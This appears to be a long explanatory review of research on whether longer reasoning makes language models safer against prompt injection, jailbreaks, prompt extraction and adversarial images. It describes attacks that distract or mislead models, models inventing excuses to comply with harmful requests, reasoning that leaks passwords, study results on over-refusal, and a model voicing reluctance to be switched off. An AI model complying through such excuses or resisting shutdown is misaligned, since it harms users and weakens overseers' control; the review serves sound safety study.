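The attack makes the model's reasoning noticeably short, and the paper suggests monitoring for this. A developer could then give only the flagged requests a second, longer review, which may take less compute than longer thinking on every request. But models also think briefly about easy questions, so the monitor would need some estimate of how much thinking a request needs.

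The researchers checked whether their other attacks also worked by making the models think less. In most cases the amount of thinking hardly changed, and in some it increased. The models were already thinking for a normal length of time, so a minimum on total thinking would have done nothing against most of the attacks in the study.

The second form of interference makes a model reason about something irrelevant. The AI attacker found some of these distractions by itself, and the models sometimes used an abnormally large amount of compute in response. A minimum on total thinking doesn't help here, because a model can meet any reasonable minimum by using 8,000 tokens on a pointless puzzle and never consider harm. To guard against distraction, a reservation would have to set aside tokens only for considering harm. For example, a developer could require a separate 200-token check after the main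 reasoning, however long that reasoning was. By then the model should also have understood the request.

Zaremba and colleagues tested neither remedy. In its summary of *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI says it did not explore teaching the models to use their compute wisely, and calls this a promising area for research. A check that reads the same distracting material might be distracted too.

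At each requested level of compute, some runs used far more than others. The researchers compared the longest 5% of runs with runs of median length. Although more compute helped overall, attacks succeeded more often on average in the longest runs at every level except the lowest.

The researchers believe that these models got stuck in unproductive loops, a failure they call "nerd sniping". Some attacks may also have been more confusing, which caused both the long reasoning and the failure. In that case, cutting the reasoning short would not have prevented the failure. Under either explanation, a high token count is poor evidence that a model considered harm properly, and an auditor who checks a reservation by counting tokens could rate the failed runs highest.

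### Open models on a forced budget

OpenAI tested only its own models and did not say exactly how it lengthened their reasoning. Wu and colleagues examined the same question with 12 open models, using budget forcing to set limits of 100 to 16,000 thinking tokens.

In the prompt-injection test, a model received a main instruction, some data to work on and an unrelated instruction hidden in the data. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, ignored the hidden instruction about 35% of the time with 100 thinking tokens and about 75% with 16,000.

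This is a large gain, but it took 160 times as many tokens. Going from 100 to 16,000 tokens is a little more than seven doublings. If each doubling contributed equally, it would add between five and six percentage points, and the early tokens would again add the most per token. Even at the highest budget, about a quarter of the hidden instructions still worked.

Wu and colleagues also tested prompt extraction, in which an attacker tries to make a model reveal a secret from its instructions. OpenAI had not studied this threat. QwQ-32B kept the secret about 60% of the time at the smallest thinking budget and 80% at the largest. As with prompt injection, the model had an explicit rule to follow, and more thinking gave it more chance to notice that the rule applied. These figures count only leaks in the final answer. When an attacker can also read the reasoning, more thinking makes a leak more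 likely.

Longer thinking barely changed how often models refused openly harmful requests. The benchmark covers 45 categories, including personal insults and malware, and another model judged whether each answer was a refusal. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the requests at every budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens, and the other models' rates fluctuated only slightly. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because such requests are inherently ambiguous, which matches OpenAI's explanation for its own weak result.

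The flat line seems to conflict with OpenAI's StrongREJECT result, where more compute did help against harmful requests. One reason may be that StrongREJECT wraps forbidden requests in jailbreaks, so a model that thinks for longer has more chance to recognize what the user is really asking. Wu and colleagues mostly used plain requests, and a model that would write an insult after 100 tokens of thinking may be just as likely to write it after 16,000. The models also differ, since OpenAI had trained o1 to reason about its safety policies. But a lack of safety training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues also tested the safety-trained STAR-1 models.

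The type of threat therefore matters at least as much as the number of tokens reserved. An agent that reads web pages or email can apply a clear rule, which is to take instructions only from its user. A chatbot that answers questions from the public often has to decide what a rule covers, and these experiments give little reason to expect that a larger budget will help it do so.

### When the attacker is stronger

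Ambiguity does not explain all the failures. Naming the object in a photograph is a clear task, yet OpenAI's results on images were disappointing. An attacker can make a model misidentify an object by changing the image's pixels so slightly that a person hardly notices. On one set of 200 such images, attacks succeeded 46% of the time against a version of o1 that could process images, and 39% of the time at the highest compute level shown.

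*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) proposes that extra compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training, which would explain these figures. A model that has badly misread an image cannot apply a rule to what the image shows, however long it thinks. If this is right, extra compute helps most with models that are already fairly robust.

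The researchers tested the idea on three related models that read images. The models differed in how much adversarial training, or training on attacked examples, they had received. The first had none, the second had a light version applied only to the part that processes images, and the third had it throughout. The attacker had full access to each model's internals and adjusted the image step by step until the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The number of steps measures how much work the attack took.

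These were not reasoning models, so McDonald and colleagues added compute in a cruder way. They told the model to trust a written description of the object if the image conflicted with it, and repeated the description up to five times. The table compares prompts without this rule to prompts that repeated the description five times. Each figure is an average over four images and three properties (colour, shape and texture).

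| Adversarial training | Steps needed when the attacker could change pixels a lot | Steps needed when the attacker could change them less |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 without the rule, 7.4 with it | 5.7 without the rule, 7.0 with it |
| Light | 6.7 without the rule, 9.2 with it | 18.8 without the rule, 27.2 with it |
| Throughout | 25.4 without the rule, 63.2 with it | No success within 100 steps |

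Two patterns in the results fit the hypothesis. With the additional compute, the stronger attack took about one more step against the unprotected model and 38 more against the most robust one. The compute helped the lightly trained model little against large changes, but added more than eight steps when the changes were smaller and the images closer to those it had trained on.

In the intermediate results for the most robust model, including the description once raised the average from 25.4 steps to 50.8. Four more repetitions raised it only to 63.2, so the first inclusion accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain.

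In another experiment, the researchers told the models to ignore any text in an image and then attacked them. They measured the attacker's loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the attacker's target text. After 100 steps, adding the rule raised the loss from 13.5 to 21.2 for the most robust model, making it harder to attack. For the unprotected model, the rule lowered the loss from 6.4 to 2.9, so it seemed to make the model easier to attack. This happened even though the researchers had started the model's answer with a description that complied with the rule, so safety-minded words in the output gave no protection by themselves. The figures average only two runs, so the direction of each change is more trustworthy than its size.

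The evidence from actual reasoning is a little less clear. McDonald and colleagues asked three models to name the object in the same 200 altered images, with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning raised accuracy from 62.0% to 73.0% for the most robust model, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one and from 38.0% to 44.5% for the unprotected one. They count only the first two gains as statistically significant, but they use a strict threshold of 1%, and the third would have passed the more common 5%. So reasoning probably helped the unprotected model too, but by less.

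Greater size did not make up for a lack of robustness. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, a much larger model without this protection, improved only from 27.0% to 27.5% on a harder version of the test.

The researchers also forced a true reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, to think for up to thousands of tokens per image. Its accuracy on attacked images rose significantly only after they had made its image-processing part more robust. One image showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. With 2,048 thinking tokens each, the strengthened model noted the snout 28 times, while the original model misperceived the insect, mentioned the snout four times, described it as absent and gave the wrong answer.

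McDonald and colleagues worked mostly with small models and only with attacks on images, so the result may not carry over to text. They also caution that adversarial training can harm a model's ordinary performance, and they don't recommend it for every model. If the pattern holds more widely, reserving compute can supplement robust training but is a poor substitute for it. A company that adds guaranteed thinking to a cheap, easily fooled model may gain very little.

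### Results by effort in recent system cards

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. Newer evidence can be found in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Anthropic has published some comparisons with and without extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons longer before answering. On openly harmful requests, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports slightly better results with thinking, but the margins of error overlap. For prompt injection, the results depend on the test. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* reproduces figures showing that thinking helped Claude Opus 4.5 resist attacks on coding agents. HackerNoon's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that, on another benchmark, thinking made Opus 4.6 more vulnerable to certain injections.

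| Test | Model | Unsafe or successful without extended thinking | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | Claude Opus 4 | 3.12% | 2.33% |
| Openly harmful requests | Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.55% | 0.94% |
| Injection against a coding agent, 1 attempt | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Injection against a coding agent, 200 attempts | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| Injection against a coding agent, 200 attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
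| Injection on a separate benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 21.7% |

For Opus 4.5, extended thinking cut a persistent attacker's success rate by about two-fifths. The next model stopped every attack in the same test without extended thinking, so reserving compute for it would not have helped. On the other benchmark, guaranteeing more thinking might have made the results worse. The last four rows all concern prompt injection, so a customer could not have predicted from the name of the threat whether more thinking would help, make no difference or do harm.

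The kind of work an agent does can affect an attack's chance of success more than whether the agent thinks. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. No attacks succeeded against the same model in a coding environment.

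OpenAI's recent system cards could include more on this question. OpenAI promises curves showing how performance changes with reasoning effort in the introduction to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). However, the card's main prompt-injection table has only one score per model, and its description of the jailbreak test covers the attacker's budget but not the model's reasoning effort.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company runs all its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because these account for the vast majority of use, and measures dangerous capabilities at maximum effort. Testing safety at the lowest settings is a sensible precaution if thinking makes a model safer, since most customers will then get a model at least as safe as the one OpenAI tested. But it would miss any harm that appears only when the model thinks for longer, as happened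 with Opus 4.6 on one benchmark. A test at a single setting also cannot show what additional safety compute would achieve.

Changes between models have been larger than most of these differences. On OpenAI's test of injections through search and function calls, where 1 is a perfect score, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.423, GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.697, and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.910. Part of that rise may reflect familiarity with the test data. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.4 card that its injection tests came from the same data it had used in training, so they did not measure resistance to new attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* credits new training techniques for a further improvement on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, where GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

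As models improve, reserving compute for considering harms has fewer attacks left to stop. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. On a broader injection test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Reserving compute could lower the rate on that test by at most two percentage points, though that could still matter for an agent that reads thousands of hostile pages.

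Progress has been less steady on harmful requests than on injection attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls the model the company's most robust yet on an external injection benchmark. But Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It handled these requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat product. A developer with a similar problem should probably try clearer instructions before increasing the thinking budget, since Wu and colleagues found almost no benefit from larger budgets on openly harmful requests.

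## When longer thinking makes a model less safe

In the experiments so far, extra thinking has mostly helped or made no difference. The main exception was a prompt-injection benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with extended thinking. Other researchers have found much larger drops in safety, including in models that refused almost every harmful request before reasoning training. A model may reason its way out of a refusal or focus on irrelevant details. Even when it refuses, its chain of thought may contain dangerous material that others can read.

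### How models talk themselves into complying

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared open models before and after training on mathematics, science or programming problems. This training was only meant to improve reasoning, but it made the models much less safe. Without any jailbreaks, they complied with fewer than 5% of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT before the training and 60% to 95% afterwards. These rates include some fairly mild answers, because the threshold for compliance was 2 on a harm scale from 1 to 5.

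In one example, a user asked for a strategy for stealing customers' credit card details from a shop. The model first wrote that card theft is a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the user had said nothing of the kind. It then outlined the theft. Other chains of thought treated a request as hypothetical or as material for a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies the excuse that an attacker would otherwise have to write. Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

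The models could still recognise harm. When asked whether the same requests were safe, three of the models labelled 95% to 99% of them as unsafe. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model's chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses helped cause the harmful answers or were a by-product of a decision the model had already made. In 102 examples, they had the model rewrite the sentence containing the excuse until the excuse was gone. They compared how the original and rewritten sentences changed the model's internal state, using one score for willingness to comply and another for how harmful the request seemed. The originals raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harm score by 2.9, while the rewritten sentences changed neither by more than 0.2. When the researchers adjusted the internal state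 right after an excuse to make the request seem harmful again, the model refused more often. The excuses therefore seem to help cause the harmful answers.

All the models reasoned for 500 tokens, so the study tests the content of their reasoning rather than its length. It does show that a fairly short chain of thought is easily long enough to contain an excuse.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found the same problem with jailbreak prompts. They used 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a set based on tactics real users have tried. They divided each chain of thought into identifying the risk, analysing it and planning the response. In 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's failures, the model identified the risk, but its later reasoning overrode that judgement. Across five models, 57% to 59% of these reversals happened because the model treated adding a warning as enough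 to make the answer acceptable. In another 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent.

Mao and colleagues report a higher share than Yong and Bach partly because they count harmful answers that come with a warning. Innocent reinterpretations alone make up about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's failures, which is within Yong and Bach's range.

In most of these failures, the model did consider the harm and made its mistake afterwards. Reserving compute only to get a model to notice harm would therefore prevent few of them.

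### Training a model to keep to its verdict

To remedy the problem, Yong and Bach added just 50 of STAR-1's examples of reasoning about safety rules to the 1,000 problems used to train one of the 7-billion-parameter models, then repeated the training. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as the original on mathematics and science tests.

About 37% of the trained model's safe answers still followed a chain of thought containing an excuse. The training mainly stopped the model from acting on its excuses, so an excuse in the chain does not prove that the answer will be harmful.

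Mao and colleagues tried two more targeted repairs. In one, they kept the part of each chain that recognised the harm, rewrote the faulty analysis and plan, and trained the model on the result. In the other, they left the faulty reasoning in place, added a self-check at the end, and trained the model only on the check and the answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over five safety tests and four tests of science, mathematics and coding.

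| Safety training | Attack success rate | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 85.8 |
| STAR-1 examples | 14.9% | 77.0 |
| Added self-check | 9.9% | 83.6 |
| Rewritten analysis and plan | 6.1% | 84.9 |

Self-check training taught the model to correct a chain that had already gone wrong, which is encouraging for the idea of a short, separate safety check after the main reasoning. Without that training, a model given another 200 tokens might produce another excuse. The main results of both studies also leave out over-refusal, so some of the improvement may have come with more refusals of harmless requests.

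### Thinking on, off and shortened

If a model's reasoning produces the excuse, removing the reasoning should make the model safer. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2025) tested this on DeepSeek's R1 models without retraining them. One condition gave the model an empty thinking stage, so it had to answer at once. Another started its chain of thought with a remark that it could answer without thinking much. A third kept it thinking until it had tried to stop ten times or had reached 10,000 tokens.

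All three conditions were safer than the models' normal thinking, and having no chain of thought was the safest. So safety did not simply decline as the chain grew longer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model with no chain of thought relies on the refusal behavior it learned in training, while a model forced to keep thinking can reconsider unsafe reasoning.

In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) also switched thinking off and measured how this affected the models' other abilities. The table shows how often five open models refused plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT and jailbreaks from WildJailbreak.

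| Model | Harmful requests refused, full thinking | Harmful requests refused, no thinking | Jailbreaks refused, full thinking | Jailbreaks refused, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 37.3% | 79.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 46.0% | 88.5% | 5.8% | 9.4% |
| s1.1-32B | 49.4% | 64.8% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.2% | 99.2% | 28.3% | 89.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 95.0% | 98.3% | 10.7% | 59.7% |

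Every model refused more with thinking off, but most also became much less capable. R1-Distill-Llama-70B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 71.6% to 41.2%.

That model's gain on jailbreaks also looks suspiciously large. It refused 89.1% of them without thinking, while the chat model it was built from refused only 19.5%. A return to the chat model's refusal behavior can't explain a rate more than four times as high. The model may have started refusing anything unusual, and Zhao and colleagues did not run an over-refusal test that would show this.

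The researchers also replaced each chain of thought with a summary written by GPT-4o, which shortened the reasoning but kept its main content. On jailbreaks, this changed the refusal rate by less than four percentage points for every model. On plain harmful requests, the three weakest models' refusal rates rose by 5 to 19 points. For jailbreaks at least, the content of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than its length.

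This may help explain why Wu and colleagues found that refusals of openly harmful requests barely changed between 100 and 16,000 thinking tokens. A model can write an excuse in one sentence, so most of the drop in refusals could happen within the first 100 tokens, and an experiment that starts at 100 would miss it.

In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking modes in nine models under four kinds of jailbreak. The most useful results come from four small Qwen3 models, because users can switch their thinking on and off. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, thinking raised the attack success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. Against the largest Qwen3 model tested, which has 8 billion parameters, the most effective attack succeeded 22.9% of the time without thinking and 40.2% with it.

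Results on a second set of requests are in the same direction. For one attack, however, they are almost identical to the AdvBench figures in all four models, which looks like a copying error. The gaps are often larger for DeepSeek's models, but Yang compared separate DeepSeek models with different training, so thinking may not be the only cause.

Yang then left thinking on but changed its opening sentence to one that committed the model to checking whether the request was safe and refusing immediately if it was not. With this change, the success rate of the most effective attack on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 40.2% to zero on AdvBench. For the same type of attack on a model of the same size that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, the rate fell from 58.6% to 12.5%.

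This is some of the best evidence that directed thinking can improve safety where general thinking reduces it. Yang found almost no explicit safety checks in the models' reasoning without the opening sentence, but they appeared in 69% of the Qwen3 chains when it was added. However, the sentence also included an instruction to refuse, and Yang did not measure over-refusal, so the improvement may not come entirely from better judgement.

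All three studies also found that harmful answers tended to come with more text or longer thinking. This is weak evidence that length itself makes answers harmful, because compliance may cause the extra length. A model that complies has to plan an answer, while one that refuses can stop after a few sentences.

Reasoning also had mixed effects on commercial models in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's systems. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that Claude models resisted one jailbreak scenario better with reasoning off, and that Claude Opus 4 did better without reasoning on tests for scheming. Across the exercise, though, reasoning models tended to perform best. The non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were clearly easier to jailbreak.

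In one failure from the exercise, a user tried to trick Claude Opus 4 into repeating its instructions, which told it to protect a password. In its chain of thought, the model identified the trick and concluded that it should not reveal the password. It then quoted the password in its answer while explaining that the user's message did not match it. More time to consider the rule would probably not have helped, because the model had already reached the right conclusion.

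### Why safety training matters

Safety drops most in open models that learned to reason with little or no practice in applying safety rules. Their chat versions had learned to refuse harmful requests. Later training rewarded the models for working through whatever problem they received, and they seem to have treated harmful requests the same way. Guaranteeing such a model a minimum amount of general thinking could make it even less safe.

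Longer thinking is less of a problem for models that have learned to reason about rules. OpenAI trained o1 this way, and extra compute generally made the o1 models harder to attack in experiments by Zaremba and colleagues. Yong and Bach's remedy also suggests that the problem comes from the training rather than from reasoning itself, although they demonstrated it on small models.

Safety training by a leading developer does not entirely remove the risk. Reasoning still made Claude Opus 4 worse on some of OpenAI's tests, and higher reasoning effort did not protect OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models against attacks aimed at their reasoning.

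All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect today. A developer can check a current model for the effect by running the same safety tests with thinking off and with several lengths of thinking. If thinking can't be turned off, the lowest effort setting is the closest substitute.

### When longer reasoning goes astray

Thinking can also cause mistakes without any excuse or attacker. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and several other institutions, reports a search for tasks on which models do worse as they think for longer. In one, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 almost always answered correctly without extended thinking. With long reasoning,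 its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% because it kept trying to use the probabilities.

The researchers also tested nine models on 15 sets of questions about attitudes that could matter for the safety of advanced AI. The topics included whether the model would accept being switched off, accept a change to its goals, or seek power. The table shows the clearest trends.

| Model | Questions | Effect of longer thinking |
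|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Accepting being switched off | Worse: acceptable answers fell from 60% to 47% |
| OpenAI o3 | Accepting being switched off | Slightly better: from 72% to 76% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | Accepting being switched off | Better |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Accepting being switched off | Stable, at 71% to 72% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | Preferring short-term rewards | Worse |

Most of the other results were flat or too noisy to show a trend. On questions about accepting new goals, several models did worse when they went from no reasoning to some, then levelled off as they reasoned for longer.

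With no extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to say it had no sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often said it was reluctant to stop interacting with people and helping them, though it questioned whether the feeling was real or simulated. Gema and colleagues treat this as a warning that a model can seem less safe when it thinks for longer.

The warning is reasonable, but the result should be interpreted cautiously. The questions measure what a model says about being switched off, not whether it would resist. The short denial may also be a stock phrase from training, in which case the longer answer could be more informative. The researchers chose to focus on this set of questions because its trends were clear. With 135 combinations of model and question set, a few might show a trend by chance, though a 13-point fall is harder to attribute to chance.

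The distraction results also suggest that a reservation may be safer if it lets a model stop once it has settled the question than if it sets a quota the model has to fill. In the main experiments, the researchers told the models to use their whole thinking budget. When they said instead that the models need not use all of it, Claude Opus 4 lost less accuracy on a counting task with irrelevant computer code, and both Claude 4 models lost less on a task of predicting students' grades.

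### When other people can read the reasoning

A visible chain of thought can be harmful even if the final answer is safe. Anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning, and some commercial services show it too. Wu and colleagues argue that longer thinking adds risk when the reasoning is visible, because every extra token is another chance to write something harmful.

Their argument uses a simple bound. Suppose each token has at least a probability p of being harmful, whatever came before it. The probability that one token is harmless is then at most 1 − p, and the probability that all L tokens are harmless is at most (1 − p)^L. This gives:

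probability of at least one harmful token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, or one token in 10,000, the minimum risk grows as follows:

| Visible thinking tokens | Minimum probability of a leak |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | About 10% |
| 16,000 | About 80% |

The steep rise depends on the assumption that the risk per token never falls below p. In practice it probably does. Once a model has decided to refuse and is choosing polite wording, the next token is very unlikely to reveal anything. If the risk started at 0.0001 and halved after every 1,000 tokens, the total risk would level off at about 18%. Even without this assumption, adding tokens to a visible chain cannot remove a leak that is already there.

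Wu and colleagues checked the prediction by searching the chains for harmful content. For a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the share of chains without harmful content on prompt injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. On attempts to extract a secret, it fell by roughly 60%. The decline on harmful requests was smaller, between 20% and 40% across the models.

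How much a leak matters depends on what the attacker wants:

- **Secrets:** A password or confidential instruction is lost as soon as it appears in a visible chain, even if the answer withholds it.
- **Dangerous instructions:** A chain that works out how to build a bomb before refusing may give the user what they asked for.
- **Prompt injection:** The attacker usually wants to change the model's answer or actions, so a chain that repeats the hidden instruction and then ignores it does little harm.

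Models leak dangerous material in their reasoning often enough to matter. When Jiang and colleagues judged the R1 models' reasoning and answers separately, 22.4% of the responses to StrongREJECT combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. A tester who read only the answers would have counted all of these responses as safe. If a product shows its reasoning to users, its developer needs to test that reasoning as well as the answer, especially before guaranteeing longer reasoning.

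Hiding the chain solves most of this problem, but many reasoning models can use tools, such as a web search or a payment system, while they think. A hidden instruction could then trigger a harmful action before the model answers. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call outside software from within their reasoning. One model, Phi-4-reasoning, avoided every unsafe call with 100 thinking tokens but only about 87% of them with 8,000. The models had no real tools, so the experiment shows that the risk is plausible but doesn't measure how large it is in commercial agents.

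Attackers can also sometimes extract reasoning that a developer meant to hide. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which people tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their chains of thought. Both models did so at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

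## Checking whether thinking improves refusal decisions

Reserving compute for considering harm is worthwhile only if the thinking corrects mistakes on both harmful and harmless requests. If it just makes a model refuse more of everything, the developer could get the same effect from a stricter instruction with almost no extra compute. If it makes the model comply with more of everything, it makes the model less safe. If the answers stay the same, the tokens are wasted. Many of the studies of longer thinking tested only harmful requests, so their results can't distinguish better decisions from a general shift toward refusing or complying.

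In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Princeton researchers Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open reasoning models on harmful and harmless prompts. The models were Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which range from 7 to 20 billion parameters. The 2,500 harmful prompts consisted of 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and 500 prompts from FORTRESS, a set about threats such as terrorism and chemical weapons. The 2,885 harmless prompts came from three collections of questions that tend to provoke unnecessary refusals. Four safety classifiers judged whether each final answer was a refusal.

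The researchers chose hard prompts because the safer models almost never fail on many older benchmarks. The error rates are therefore far higher than in ordinary use. With normal thinking, Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts and refused 6.0% of the harmless ones, while gpt-oss-20b complied with 26.5% of the harmful prompts and refused 44.9% of the harmless ones.

### Predicting the answer before the thinking

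Ri and colleagues trained a simple predictor to forecast whether each model's final answer would be a refusal. The predictor computes a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the text inside the model at the first thinking token. The researchers tested it on prompts it had not trained on.

The predictor's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a random request the model went on to refuse than to a random one it went on to answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The predictor's yes-or-no forecasts were right 76% to 88% of the time, averaged over refusals and compliances. A predictor that saw only the text of the first token did little better than guessing. Most of the signal appeared as the model finished reading the prompt, before it had written anything.

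The thinking may still affect the decision, even when the decision can be predicted early. Similarly, you can often tell from an arithmetic problem whether a model will solve it, even if the model needs to write out the steps to do so. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that early prediction isn't a failure in itself, since some requests are so clear that the right decision is easy. To learn whether the thinking matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

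### Cutting the chain and switching it off

The researchers sampled eight chains of thought for each prompt and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length. From each shortened chain, and from the full one, they sampled eight final answers. They measured how much the eight answers disagreed:

disagreement = 4 × q × (1 − q)

where q is the fraction of the answers that are refusals. Eight identical answers score 0 and an even split scores 1. Seven refusals and one compliance score 0.44. The average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut for every model, so more than half of the chains must have produced eight identical answers. It fell further as the researchers kept more of the chain.

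Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking mostly continues in the direction the opening set. The measure alone doesn't quite establish this, because it compares the answers from a shortened chain with one another, not with the answer after the full chain. A chain could produce eight refusals at the 20% cut and eight harmful answers when complete, and the disagreement would be zero both times.

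Judging by the error rates at each length, three of the models tended to comply more with both kinds of request as they thought for longer, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both. The later thinking therefore changed some answers without clearly improving judgement. Forcing the models to think past their normal stopping point made little further difference, which is a bad sign for reserving compute through a quota of general thinking.

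The simplest experiment compared thinking with no thinking. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 32 answers in each condition and labeled the prompt by whether most of them were refusals. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Where labels changed, no model improved on both error rates. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning became more compliant, and gpt-oss-20b became more cautious. A more lenient measure, which counted any shift in the refusal rate, gave much the same result, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

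Thinking changes these models' decisions on up to 30% of prompts, but it seems to affect their general willingness to refuse more than their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Part of the effect may also come from turning thinking off, since a model that has learned to think before every answer may behave oddly without a chain of thought.

The finding may not extend to much larger models, which the researchers did not test. They used ready-made jailbreaks and did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies. They also did not test prompt injection, where extra thinking has helped most in other experiments.

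### Sentences that look like deliberation

Chains of thought often read like deliberation: a model may write that a request looks dangerous, then that the user could be a student, then return to its doubts. Ri and colleagues tested whether these swings affect the answer. They sampled four chains for each of 500 prompts, half of them harmful, and had three commercial models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, compliance or neither. For each swing, they made two versions of the chain, one ending before the swing and one ending after it, and sampled 100 answers from each.

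Suppose 97 of the 100 answers are refusals before the swing and 96 are refusals after it. The outcome is already settled before the swing, even though the text appears to show a change of mind. The researchers call an outcome locked when at least 95% of the answers agree. About 74% of all swings happened when the outcome was locked, and depending on the model, 71% to 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect on the answer.

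Real deliberation occurred but was rare, with only 15% to 34% of chains containing any swing. Of the swings that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the answer in the direction the text implied. Based on the researchers' counts, about 28% of gpt-oss-20b's swings had a significant effect, compared with 8% of Qwen3-8B's. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with deliberative alignment, which may have strengthened the link between its reasoning and its answers, but the models also differ in other ways.

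The test cannot measure whether a chain of thought influenced the answer when it favors refusal from beginning to end, because it then contains no swing. The test does show that an auditor shouldn't treat a paragraph about possible harms as proof that the model used it to decide its answer.

### Safety methods that mostly change how often a model refuses

Ri and colleagues then applied nine published safety methods to the four models. Three insert safety text while the model thinks, and six retrain the model. None of the 36 combinations lowered both error rates.

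One of the retraining methods used the STAR-1 examples. The STAR-1 safety tests did not count refusals of harmless requests, and the Princeton results suggest that this omission was important.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before STAR-1 | After | Harmless requests refused, before STAR-1 | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 41.0% | 6.0% | 45.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 39.2% | 21.2% | 49.8% |
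| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 35.8% | 38.5% | 45.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 71.7% | 44.9% | 14.8% |

For the first three models, the training reduced harmful answers but increased unnecessary refusals. It had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-20b, perhaps because the new examples overwrote some of OpenAI's safety training. Adding a safety method to an already careful model could make the model much less safe.

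The methods that insert safety text also reduced the number of swings in nearly every comparison. Ri and colleagues see this as a loss of deliberation. That is debatable, because Zhang and colleagues found that training on examples with less wavering made a model harder to jailbreak. The two error rates are stronger evidence against these methods than the number of swings, because whether a model decides correctly matters more than whether it hesitates.

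### Where in the chain the outcome forms

Some prompts produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. The model's internal state at the end of the prompt is the same on every run, so the difference must come from the tokens it samples afterwards. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied how much of this variation depends on the chain of thought. They used 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts and four open models, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They generated five chains for each prompt and five answers for each chain.

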